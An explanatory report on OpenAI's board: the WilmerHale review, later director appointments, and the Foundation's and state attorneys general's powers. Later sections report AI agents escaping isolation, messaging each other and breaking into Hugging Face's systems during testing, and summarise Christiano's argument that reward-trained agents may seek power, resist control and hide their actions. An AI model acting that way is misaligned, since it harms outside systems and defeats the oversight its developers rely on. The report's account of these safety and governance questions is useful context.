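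It is harder to tell how closely WilmerHale looked at Brockman. Sutskever had written a separate memo criticising him, and Musk's lawyers had to go to court to get it. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld an order for Sutskever to produce the memo, which she said the board had "reviewed before firing Sam Altman", according to MLex (2025). OpenAI's summary describes a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman alone, but on the press call Taylor at one point described it as a breakdown with "Sam and Greg". The new board expressed full confidence in both men but reported no finding on the complaints against Brockman. WilmerHale may have examined those complaints and found little merit in them, or it may have treated them as a side issue.

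### Whether a full written report exists

WilmerHale probably never wrote a full report of its review. Farrow said he had confirmed that the firm delivered its findings only in oral briefings, and that nothing came out of the review except a press release of about 800 words. OODA Loop wrote in March 2024 that the lawyers had submitted a report, which OpenAI did not publish, but that could be a loose way of describing the end of the investigation. OpenAI's announcement fits Farrow's account better. It says WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times" and mentions the firm's findings and the record it developed, but never a written report. The lawyers must still have kept notes and collected documents.

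Farrow said many legal experts he spoke to found this extraordinary. He contrasted it with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, two companies that collapsed after accounting scandals, which led to published reports hundreds of pages long. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because Enron and WorldCom were listed companies whose investors had lost fortunes, while OpenAI was privately held and nobody had accused it of a comparable fraud. De Bretteville's remarks suggest that many companies would have kept the findings private. OpenAI also had reason to be cautious, because Musk had first sued it on 29 February 2024, eight days before it announced the results, and a detailed report would have interested his lawyers.

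Still, even a board with good reasons for secrecy can keep a written report confidential and show it to each new director. With only oral briefings, directors who joined on or after 8 March 2024 would have had to rely on what Taylor and Summers told them, or ask WilmerHale to brief them again. They would have supervised Altman without a full account of why their predecessors had stopped trusting him. It would also have been harder for anyone to check whether the public summary was fair.

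Musk's lawsuit eventually made public much of what the review had not. Eslinger (2025) reported in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* that a magistrate judge had ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's dismissal because they were relevant to Musk's claims. The public then learned about Sutskever's 52-page memo and his reliance on Murati, and heard the former directors explain themselves under oath. WilmerHale had interviewed many of the same people two years earlier, when their memories were fresher.

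### The changes announced with the result

OpenAI announced four changes to its governance alongside the findings. The board adopted new corporate governance guidelines and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. It set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report problems, and it created more board committees, including one on mission and strategy.

The hotline is the change most clearly connected to the crisis, because executives had taken their complaints about Altman to individual directors in private. It gives staff another way to raise such complaints, anonymously. The protection it offers depends on who reads the reports and whether the reports reach directors without passing through management. The announcement does not specify either.

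None of the four changes affected who could appoint or remove directors, and OpenAI did not say whether WilmerHale had recommended any of the changes. They could make a board better informed, but a board that wanted to dismiss Altman again would still have faced the pressure from employees and Microsoft that defeated the previous board.

### The dispute over the review's credibility

The former directors did not accept that the review had settled the matter. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that Altman had worked against the board's oversight and fostered a "toxic culture of lying", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. Around the same time Toner said on The TED AI Show podcast that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT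 launch on Twitter* reported that Taylor replied he was disappointed she "continues to revisit these issues" and cited WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal was not based on concerns about safety, finances or statements to outsiders.

Taylor and Summers answered at greater length in The Economist, citing WilmerHale's standing and the number of interviews and documents. They also said they had found Altman forthcoming in "six months of nearly daily contact with the company", according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). Their experience deserves some weight, since they had watched Altman work and most of his critics outside the company had not. But it covers the period after the crisis, when he knew that directors were watching him closely, so he could still have misled the previous board.

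Their use of the review has a more serious weakness. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that Toner's concern is not among those WilmerHale ruled out. The list mentions investors, customers and business partners, but Toner's complaint was that Altman had been dishonest with the board. WilmerHale traced the dismissal to a loss of trust, so it makes little sense to cite its findings against her account.

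Taylor and Summers also wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. The published finding is about what motivated the old board, not whether there was cause for concern. Honesty and safety are also hard to separate at a company like OpenAI. At the trial, Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. If that were true, a director could object to the lie, the missing review or both. Schizer testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

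McCauley testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". On this view, a board with no particular safety worry could still be unable to oversee safety, because it could not rely on what it heard. WilmerHale's finding about the directors' motives does not contradict her argument.

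Critics also question whether the committee could have reached any other conclusion. Taylor and Summers got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. Altman had accepted both, and a recommendation to dismiss him again could have restarted the staff revolt they had joined the board to end. They could reply that the former directors had also agreed to their appointment, and that any new director needed both sides' approval. This answers the charge that they were Altman's nominees, but they were still under pressure to avoid another conflict.

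The findings are some evidence that WilmerHale did not simply write what Altman wanted. During the negotiations, he had sought a statement clearing him of wrongdoing, but WilmerHale found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its authority. A firm trying only to please him would probably have left those findings out. The new board's declaration of full confidence is more open to doubt, because OpenAI published no reasoning for it beyond the summary.

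The trial in 2026 did not resolve the disagreement. Former directors testified that they had removed Altman over a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", Bloomberg Government reported, which matches the reason they gave in November 2023. Altman testified that there had clearly been "a breakdown of trust between me and the board", but he blamed misunderstandings and said he had not been trying to deceive anyone. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, KTVU reported, so it did not have to choose between the two accounts.

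## Whom has OpenAI appointed since, and how?

After the November 2023 settlement, OpenAI had three directors and had to find more. By September 2026 it had added nine people from outside the company and returned Sam Altman to the board. Each time, it announced who the new directors were and why it valued them, but said very little about how it had found them.

Directors appointed before October 2025 joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI restructured that month, everyone on the board except Zico Kolter also became a director of OpenAI Group. Some directors also sit on the Safety and Security Committee (the "safety committee" below), which reviews OpenAI's models before release. The table lists the reasons OpenAI or the Foundation gave for appointments at the time.

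| Date | Person | Background | Reason | Board and committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician; former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Experience of leading global organisations and dealing with complex regulation | Both boards |
| 8 March 2024 | Nicole Seligman | Lawyer; former general counsel of Sony | Same | Both boards; safety committee from May 2024 |
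| 8 March 2024 | Fidji Simo | Chief executive of Instacart; former head of the Facebook app | Same | Nonprofit board |
| 8 March 2024 | Sam Altman (return) | OpenAI's chief executive | The board's confidence in him after the WilmerHale review | Both boards; safety committee in 2024 |
| 13 June 2024 | Paul Nakasone | Retired general; led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command | Cybersecurity | Both boards; safety committee |
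| 8 August 2024 | Zico Kolter | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | AI safety and alignment | Foundation only, observer at Group; chairs safety committee |
| 14 January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi | Chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners, part of BlackRock | Finance and infrastructure | Both boards |
| November 2025 | Larry Summers (departure) | Economist; director since November 2023 | Resigned after revelations about his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein | Left the board |
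| By May 2026 | Fidji Simo (departure) | Became an OpenAI executive | – | Left the board |
| 21 July 2026 | David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | Experience of leading global institutions and widening access through technology | Both boards; no committee announced |
| 21 July 2026 | Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Same | Both boards; no committee announced |
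| 9 September 2026 | Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher and US government adviser | Technical judgement and work on AI safety in government | Foundation only, observer at Group; safety committee |

The OpenAI Foundation has posted other news since Christiano's appointment, but nothing about its board. Unless someone has left without an announcement, the Foundation has eleven directors: Bret Taylor as chair, Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Nakasone, Kolter, Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince and Christiano. All but Kolter and Christiano would also have a vote on OpenAI Group's board.

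Simo went from supervising Altman as a director to working for him. She was OpenAI's head of product and business until July 2026, when she stepped down to recover from a chronic illness, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down* (2026). A director who may want a job from the chief executive has a reason to stay on good terms with him, though nothing suggests that Simo was a lenient director.

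### What OpenAI has disclosed about its search

A week before the first appointments, Ghosh (2024) wrote in *OpenAI to name new board members in March, Washington Post reports* that the board was looking for six members with expertise in fields from technology to safety and policy. Sources had told Reuters earlier that investors were unlikely to get a seat. By January 2025 the board had added six outsiders, so it seems to have kept to the planned number. Their expertise matched the plan less closely. Nakasone had led government agencies and Desmond-Hellmann sat on the president's council of science advisers, but none of the six was mainly a policy specialist, and the last to join was a financier.

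When announcing new directors, OpenAI has not said who led the search, whether a search firm helped or how many candidates the board considered. By contrast, it announced in March 2026 that it was looking for an executive director to run the Foundation's charitable work, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), and the post was still empty in June.

In March 2024 OpenAI announced the "election" of three new board members. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo were the only directors before that day, so they presumably cast the votes. Altman has been a director since then and could have voted on every later appointment to the nonprofit's board. OpenAI has not said whether he voted or recused himself, and it has published no vote counts.

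It is also unclear whether Altman helped to find candidates after 2023. The best evidence is his text conversation with Microsoft's executives during the crisis. Satya Nadella suggested Desmond-Hellmann there, and she joined the board less than four months later. Her record would have put her on many lists, though, and no public evidence links Nadella's message to the board's decision. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* lists other names, including the former Netflix marketing chief Leslie Kilgore, the former Disney television executive Anne Sweeney and the former LinkedIn chief executive Jeff Weiner, but none of them joined. Even if Microsoft's suggestions guided the later search, they would explain only one of the nine appointments.

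Several directors have ties to Facebook or Goldman Sachs. D'Angelo was once Facebook's chief technology officer, Desmond-Hellmann sat on its board and Simo ran its main app. Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, Vélez also worked there, and Ogunlesi was formerly its lead director. These overlaps suggest recruitment through personal networks, but a search firm could easily have produced the same names, since both companies have employed many people who later ran large companies.

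### From business experience to AI safety

The first three appointments added experience of running and advising large organisations, which was where the previous board had been weakest. Desmond-Hellmann had led one of the world's biggest charities. Inside Philanthropy recounts that Seligman had helped defend President Clinton during his impeachment and had managed the aftermath of the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures. OpenAI (2024) called the appointments "a first step" towards a larger board and emphasised the new directors' experience with regulators. That experience was clearly useful to OpenAI because, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Ghosh, the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining Altman's internal communications as part of an inquiry into whether investors had been misled.

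All three were women, and Fortune observed that OpenAI could be answering criticism of the all-male board that followed the crisis. The appointments offered less to critics who worried about AI itself. *What do we know about the AI knowledge and views*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked what, if anything, anyone knew about the new directors' understanding of AI. OpenAI had described their careers in detail but not their opinions about the risks of AI. Still, directors who had handled scandals and difficult chief executives could reasonably have seemed the more urgent need. Helen Toner had known a good deal about AI policy, and that had not helped the old board keep control of a company in revolt.

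The board's lack of an AI safety researcher became harder to defend on 28 May 2024, when OpenAI (2024) set up the Safety and Security Committee. The committee's first members from the board were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, the chief executive whose projects it would examine.

Nakasone joined the board and the committee 16 days later. OpenAI (2024) wanted his help protecting its supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned and that a thief could use to run a copy. Keeping intruders out has little to do with whether a model is dangerous when it works as its developers built it.

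Kolter, who joined in August, was the first of the new directors to have studied that problem. He works on robustness, the ability of a model to behave reliably even on inputs designed to make it fail. OpenAI (2024) credited him with developing the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness. In 2023 his team showed that an automated search could find ways past the safeguards of large language models. A director with that background can ask OpenAI's researchers how they tested a safeguard and judge their answer.

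By then OpenAI had met several of the demands that boardroom recruiters made in November 2023, but only one of the nine directors was an AI safety specialist.

### Financiers before a possible listing

OpenAI began turning to directors from finance well before it filed to sell shares to the public. When Ogunlesi joined in January 2025, OpenAI (2025) cited his knowledge of corporate finance and infrastructure investment. He had spent 23 years at the bank Credit Suisse before founding an investment firm that BlackRock bought for $12 billion. McKay, in *Adebayo Ogunlesi Joins OpenAI’s Board of Directors*, connected the choice to OpenAI's plans for a for-profit structure and its need for data centres and energy. Both required large sums of money, which Ogunlesi had spent his career raising and investing.

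OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy, and said it had not decided on the timing. It appointed Vélez and Vince the following month. Vélez was a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia before he founded Nubank in 2013 and built it into a digital bank with more than 135 million customers. Vince was chief risk officer and treasurer at Goldman Sachs and has run BNY since 2022. Both know what investors and regulators expect of a large financial company.

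The OpenAI Foundation did not mention a stock market listing when it announced the two appointments. It emphasised the appointees' use of technology, their "disciplined governance" and their philanthropy, and Taylor said their experience would help as OpenAI served more businesses and people. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) called the choice the clearest sign in OpenAI's governance that a listing was coming, and cited a Bloomberg report that it could happen as soon as 2027. NeoFeed attributed the motive to OpenAI itself, reporting that the company wanted people who had led large listed companies as it strengthened its governance before going public. The timing makes this motive very plausible.

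Experience of public markets is an ordinary qualification for a director of OpenAI Group. It is less clear that the Foundation needs it, because the Foundation is supposed to hold the company to its mission. Vélez and Vince do have charitable experience, since Vélez and his wife fund work on education and democratic governance, and Vince sits on the boards of a hospital and an arts centre. But because they joined both boards, preparing the company for investors also changed the board of the charity that controls it. After their appointment, three of the Foundation's ten directors had made their careers largely in finance, and Kolter was still the only AI safety researcher.

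### Paul Christiano's appointment

Seven weeks later the Foundation appointed a second one, Paul Christiano. He works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. After leaving, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later took a job advising the US government on testing advanced models. He is keeping that job but will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

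Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, however, he is a director only of the Foundation and a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. This may be how OpenAI is keeping a promise from its restructuring that, within a year, a second Foundation director would move to serving only on the Foundation's board. Christiano joined seven weeks before that deadline. Because he was new, no existing director had to give up a vote at the company.

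OpenAI's safety record was under renewed scrutiny when he joined. AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped their restraints and broken into outside computer systems without the knowledge of OpenAI's researchers, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for his view. OpenAI had released a new model, Astra, the week before the appointment. The company was also losing staff who worked on these problems. In July, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that one of its top safety and policy executives was about to leave.

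On the day of the announcement, Christiano (2026) warned in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* of a meaningful risk that people would lose control of AI catastrophically and irreversibly "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He put the risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

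Christiano's argument begins with AI systems that take over the work of AI researchers. OpenAI has predicted that it might fully automate this work within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. Once it happens, each improvement in AI would yield more and better automated researchers, who could make further improvements. The process might stall if computing power ran short or new ideas became harder to find. Christiano considers the evidence very uncertain, but thinks the feedback could be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. In that case, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. He believes the result would be AI far more capable than people.

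The other half of the argument is that developers now train agents to collect as much reward as they can. An agent trained this way might learn to seek power, resist human control and hide what it has done, if doing so tends to bring more reward. Researchers had long discussed this as a theoretical possibility, and Christiano wrote that the recent incidents suggested it was more than theoretical. If developers build much more capable systems without solving the problem, he expects people to lose control permanently and thinks most people could die.

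He considers OpenAI unprepared but joined because he thinks it could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He argues that even before governments coordinate, developers can strengthen their safeguards, slow down when necessary, share evidence about risks and agree on common standards. He was encouraged that other members of the committee and OpenAI's leaders took the danger seriously. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

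Taylor praised Christiano's work as rigorous and said he would strengthen the board's oversight. The Foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate and said it wanted people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) described the appointment as a very political signal rather than a reassuring one, because it came just as OpenAI faced new criticism of its safety procedures. TechCrunch wrote that his recusal in government would do little to ease concerns about the AI industry's influence on policy.

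A company that wanted only good publicity could have found a less awkward expert than Christiano, though Begeek's suspicion about the timing is reasonable. Altman had tried to remove Toner over her paper, yet OpenAI appointed Christiano, whose criticism was far more severe. McKay reported in *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman, Adds Three New Directors After Review* that Altman later said he should have handled a conflict with a former director, apparently Toner, "with more grace and care".

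This could mean that OpenAI has become more tolerant of dissent on its board, or that Christiano's views had become less unusual there. He cited with approval a recent post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about the dangers of AI that rapidly improves itself. His statement was also about the whole industry, so it did less harm to OpenAI than an objection to one of its products would. If he opposes the release of a model that management wants to sell, that will test the board's tolerance more.

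## What control do the OpenAI Foundation and state attorneys general have over board seats?

The OpenAI Foundation has the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It kept that right in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and the attorneys general of Delaware and California bargained over who would control it. The attorneys general cannot vote on or veto individual directors, but they obtained conditions on the makeup of the two boards and can go to court if OpenAI breaks them. Under this arrangement, Paul Christiano has a vote on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on OpenAI Group's.

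### Why the attorneys general had a say

A charity has no shareholders who could sue its directors, and its beneficiaries rarely can, so states give that job to their attorney general. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity" according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California also has authority because OpenAI has its headquarters there. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, cites a law under which the attorney general supervises charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California.

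OpenAI at first planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company, which was the nonprofit's most important asset. Under a December 2024 proposal, the new corporation would have run the business while the nonprofit paid for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan broke. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers replied on 15 May in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), writing that the petition contained "serious misconceptions"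 about OpenAI's charitable focus. OpenAI had already announced by then that the nonprofit would stay in control.

Jennings's office credits that reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The office has an interest in claiming credit, but pressure from the attorneys general is still the most likely explanation, because OpenAI had spent months defending a plan without nonprofit control and needed both offices not to object.

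### What changed in October 2025

OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. It replaced the capped-profit company with OpenAI Group and converted investors' limited claims on profit into ordinary shares with no cap on returns.

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, had reportedly held about 2% of the company and a right to all profits above the caps. In exchange, it received 26% of Group, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics who had campaigned against the original plan. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if Group's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

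Group gave the Foundation special Class N shares, which control the election of directors. Under Group's certificate of incorporation, a single Class N share gives the Foundation a majority of the votes in those elections. This majority doesn't depend on the Foundation's 26% stake. Catherine Bracy, who campaigned for California to intervene, points out that the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still control the board (Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). She thinks this is a question for the Securities and Exchange Commission, because people who buy shares in a listed OpenAI would be investing in a company whose controller might have no money in it.

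Separating board control from share ownership helps the mission, because a charity that needs cash for grants can sell shares without losing control of the board.

### Who can remove a director

The California memorandum gives the Foundation's board the "sole power" to appoint Group's directors, but it does not use the word "sole" for removal. The Foundation can remove any Group director, and under the certificate other shareholders can also remove some of them by a two-thirds vote. Those shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which is three directors on the present board of nine.

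Legal commentators disagree on whether the Foundation's shares count in that vote. Suppose every share has one vote and the Foundation still holds 26%. If its shares count and it opposes the removal, removing the director takes about 90% of the other shares. If they don't count, it takes two-thirds of the other shares, or about half of all shares. Not For Private Gain assumes that they count, but still objects that any such power lets investors punish directors who care too much about the mission.

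The shareholders' power to remove directors is limited because they cannot choose the replacements. If they vote out three directors, the Foundation can appoint three more with the same views. A removal campaign could embarrass the Foundation and perhaps make candidates reluctant to serve, but it could not give shareholders control of the board.

The Foundation also has vetoes that protect its position. Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated public benefit or its governance guidelines, sell the company, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs that approval to create new kinds of shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions for an existing class, Class B. These vetoes last as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock, so the Foundation's own directors are best placed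 to end nonprofit control.

According to the newsletter Shopifreaks, bylaws from October 2025 require two-thirds of Group's non-employee directors to agree before the company can dismiss its chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do it. The newsletter relies on an analysis by David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk. Group now has eight non-employee directors, so dismissing Sam Altman would take six votes.

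The Foundation's appointment right offers a way around this. If four of those eight directors wanted to dismiss Altman, they would be two votes short at Group. But if Christiano and Zico Kolter, who sit only on the Foundation's board, agreed with them, the six would be a majority of the Foundation's eleven directors. If the Foundation decides such matters by ordinary majority, the six could replace Altman's four supporters on Group's board, which could then vote again. The process would be ugly, and staff might revolt as they did in 2023. Still, a director with a vote only at the Foundation can matter a great deal to who runs the company.

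### The conditions on the two boards

OpenAI made broadly the same commitments to both states. The table lists those that concern the boards and what was publicly known about each by autumn 2026. Much of the information on compliance comes from a review by Not For Private Gain (2026).

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation-only directors | At least two within a year, including the safety committee's chair | Kolter and Christiano |
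| Safety committee's chair | No seat on Group's board, but may attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the same information | Kolter is chair; OpenAI has not said how often he attends |
| Independence | A majority of Group's directors | Eight of nine are not employees; Group's board judges their other ties |
| Group's committees | Only independent directors on the audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance committees | No public confirmation of who sits on them |
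| Training | Yearly sessions on the duties owed to each board, for directors who sit on both | No public confirmation |
| Notice to California | 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state | No event known to require it |
| Notice to Delaware | Advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance | OpenAI has not published any notices |
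| Public reporting | A report at least once a year on Group's progress towards the mission | None by early September 2026 |

Only the nominating committee requirement addresses how OpenAI finds directors. It keeps Altman off the committee because he is an employee. But the committee is part of Group, while the Foundation has the right to appoint directors, and OpenAI has not explained how the committee's role relates to that right. If Group's committee draws up the list of candidates and the Foundation approves it, the company has more influence over its own overseers than the formal rule suggests.

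Group's board decides whether its own directors meet the independence condition. Independent directors must not work for OpenAI and must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement, "in the determination of the PBC Board". If employment is the only bar, eight of the nine directors qualify. Not For Private Gain lists six people with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including Altman, and all six sit on Group's board. If all those ties were disqualifying, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman would qualify, and OpenAI would be in breach of the condition. Some of the ties are probably too small to bias anyone, but whether OpenAI complies could depend on which ties the board considers disqualifying, and it has not published its reasoning.

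### Counting the overlap

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also make up Group's entire board. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, sit only on the Foundation's board. The agreements require two such directors, so OpenAI would fall short if either man left the Foundation's board or joined Group's.

The California memorandum says that within a year "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair will serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, this excludes Christiano, who was not a director when OpenAI signed in October 2025, and required someone already on both boards to give up the seat at Group. Under Delaware's looser summary, the nonprofit needs only two directors who do not sit on Group's board.

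Even OpenAI's critics do not seem to argue for the stricter reading. *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company's first year under the agreements, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, though "just barely". The two readings would also have produced almost the same overlap between the boards. If one of the ten directors in office that summer had left Group's board, eight of the ten would have served on both boards. With Christiano added, nine of eleven do.

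Kolter joined the nonprofit's board more than a year before the restructuring, so the agreements cannot be the reason OpenAI chose him. He has no vote at Group because the agreements named him as the committee's first chair and barred the chair from Group's board.

The deadline very probably explains the kind of seat Christiano got. The two directors appointed in July 2026 had joined both boards, so with three months left the Foundation still needed someone else. It then presented Christiano's appointment as building on the commitments it had made to the attorneys general. His job advising the US government might also have made a vote at Group awkward.

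The condition does not explain why OpenAI chose someone so worried about its industry, since any competent outsider would have satisfied it. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked for a new director with expertise in the nonprofit's remaining duties, which mostly concern safety and security. This was more demanding than the agreements, but OpenAI did later appoint such a person.

### What the safety committee can do

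Those duties fall mainly to the Safety and Security Committee, which the agreements keep at the Foundation. They let the committee oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models, demand measures to reduce a risk, and halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. They also require a contract between the Foundation and Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over Group's actions on safety and security.

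The committee's authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. Neither the resolution nor the contract is public, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which decisions count as "safety and security". That phrase also determines when Group's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

An internal advisory group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates makes the first decision on whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The committee then has to notice any problem with that decision and step in.

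Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said the company had not pushed back. This is the best available evidence that nonprofit oversight changes what OpenAI does. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and OpenAI has not said which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. Those details matter because a week's delay to finish paperwork would be much weaker evidence than a month's delay over a dangerous capability.

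The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 was a harder test. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another but exchanged messages from May, and some later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation, but not what the committee knew at the time.

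A power to halt releases would not have prevented this, because the models did the damage during testing, before release. The committee's wider authority over development would have covered the testing, but the members could have used it only if someone had told them what was happening. They are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company.

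The Foundation could change that by itself, because the California memorandum requires Group to provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee is short of staff, the most likely reason is that the Foundation has not asked for more. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He may therefore not think the committee needs much help.

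### Can the same people oversee themselves?

The most common objection is that nine people are supposed to supervise a company they also direct. The worry is partly about legal duties, because they must weigh shareholders' returns against the mission only as directors of OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain warns that if their main loyalty is to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors becomes meaningless.

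Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. His claim was too strong even then, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman two years earlier, although the dismissal did not last. Kolter's testimony about delayed models has weakened the claim further.

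OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance. It similarly presents the Foundation's stake as a link between the charity's resources and the company's long-term value, so that commercial success pays for charitable work. The Foundation is now the largest US charity, with $167 billion in assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

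But most of the Foundation's wealth presumably consists of shares in Group, so holding back a profitable model would shrink its endowment. This gives even directors who sit only at the Foundation a reason to hesitate. The warrant adds to the pressure, because it pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the safety committee towards speed.

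The attorneys general answered the objection mostly through the conditions. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) quotes Bonta as saying that the concessions ensure that OpenAI will use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritise safety. The most persuasive part of this answer is the mission-only rule for safety and security decisions. Under that rule, a person on both boards has the same duty on each, so there is no legal conflict. The conflict remains for all other decisions, such as pricing or the timing of a stock market listing.

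The training requirement is less convincing. Outside lawyers and Group's own chief compliance officer give the sessions, so a company employee helps teach directors when to put the charity first.

Jesse Fried, a law professor, has almost the opposite complaint, that nobody with money at stake can restrain the Foundation's directors, who choose their own successors. He told Fortune (2026) that they are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He does not expect the current directors to do anything reckless soon, but he thinks a governance structure has to work for decades, under successors who may be less agreeable. Fortune also says that Altman himself selected the current board, but the public evidence does not establish this.

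Fried's complaint and the overlap objection are compatible because the Foundation's directors have a great deal of legal power, but most of them currently have reasons not to use it against the company. Moving more of them off Group's board would reduce that reluctance without changing their legal power. Four of the nine would have to leave Group's board to give people without a Group seat a majority at the Foundation. The agreements do not require more than the two such directors OpenAI already has.

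### Enforcement

One of Bonta and Jennings's two legal routes is the general law of charities, which lets them act against nonprofit directors who breach their duties. According to Not For Private Gain, they could in principle intervene if the Foundation appointed Group directors who undermined the mission, or failed to remove them. Such a case would be hard to win, because a court would have to find that the Foundation's directors breached a duty, not just that they chose poorly.

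The other route is to enforce the agreements, whose terms are much more specific, such as the requirement that OpenAI have two Foundation-only directors. Disputes over the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the memorandum stays in force until both sides agree in writing to end it. Bonta's decision not to object also depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information.

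The memorandum sets no fines, so a judge would have to decide on a remedy. Reversing the restructuring would be drastic, particularly after OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026. An order to appoint a director or publish a report is easier to imagine.

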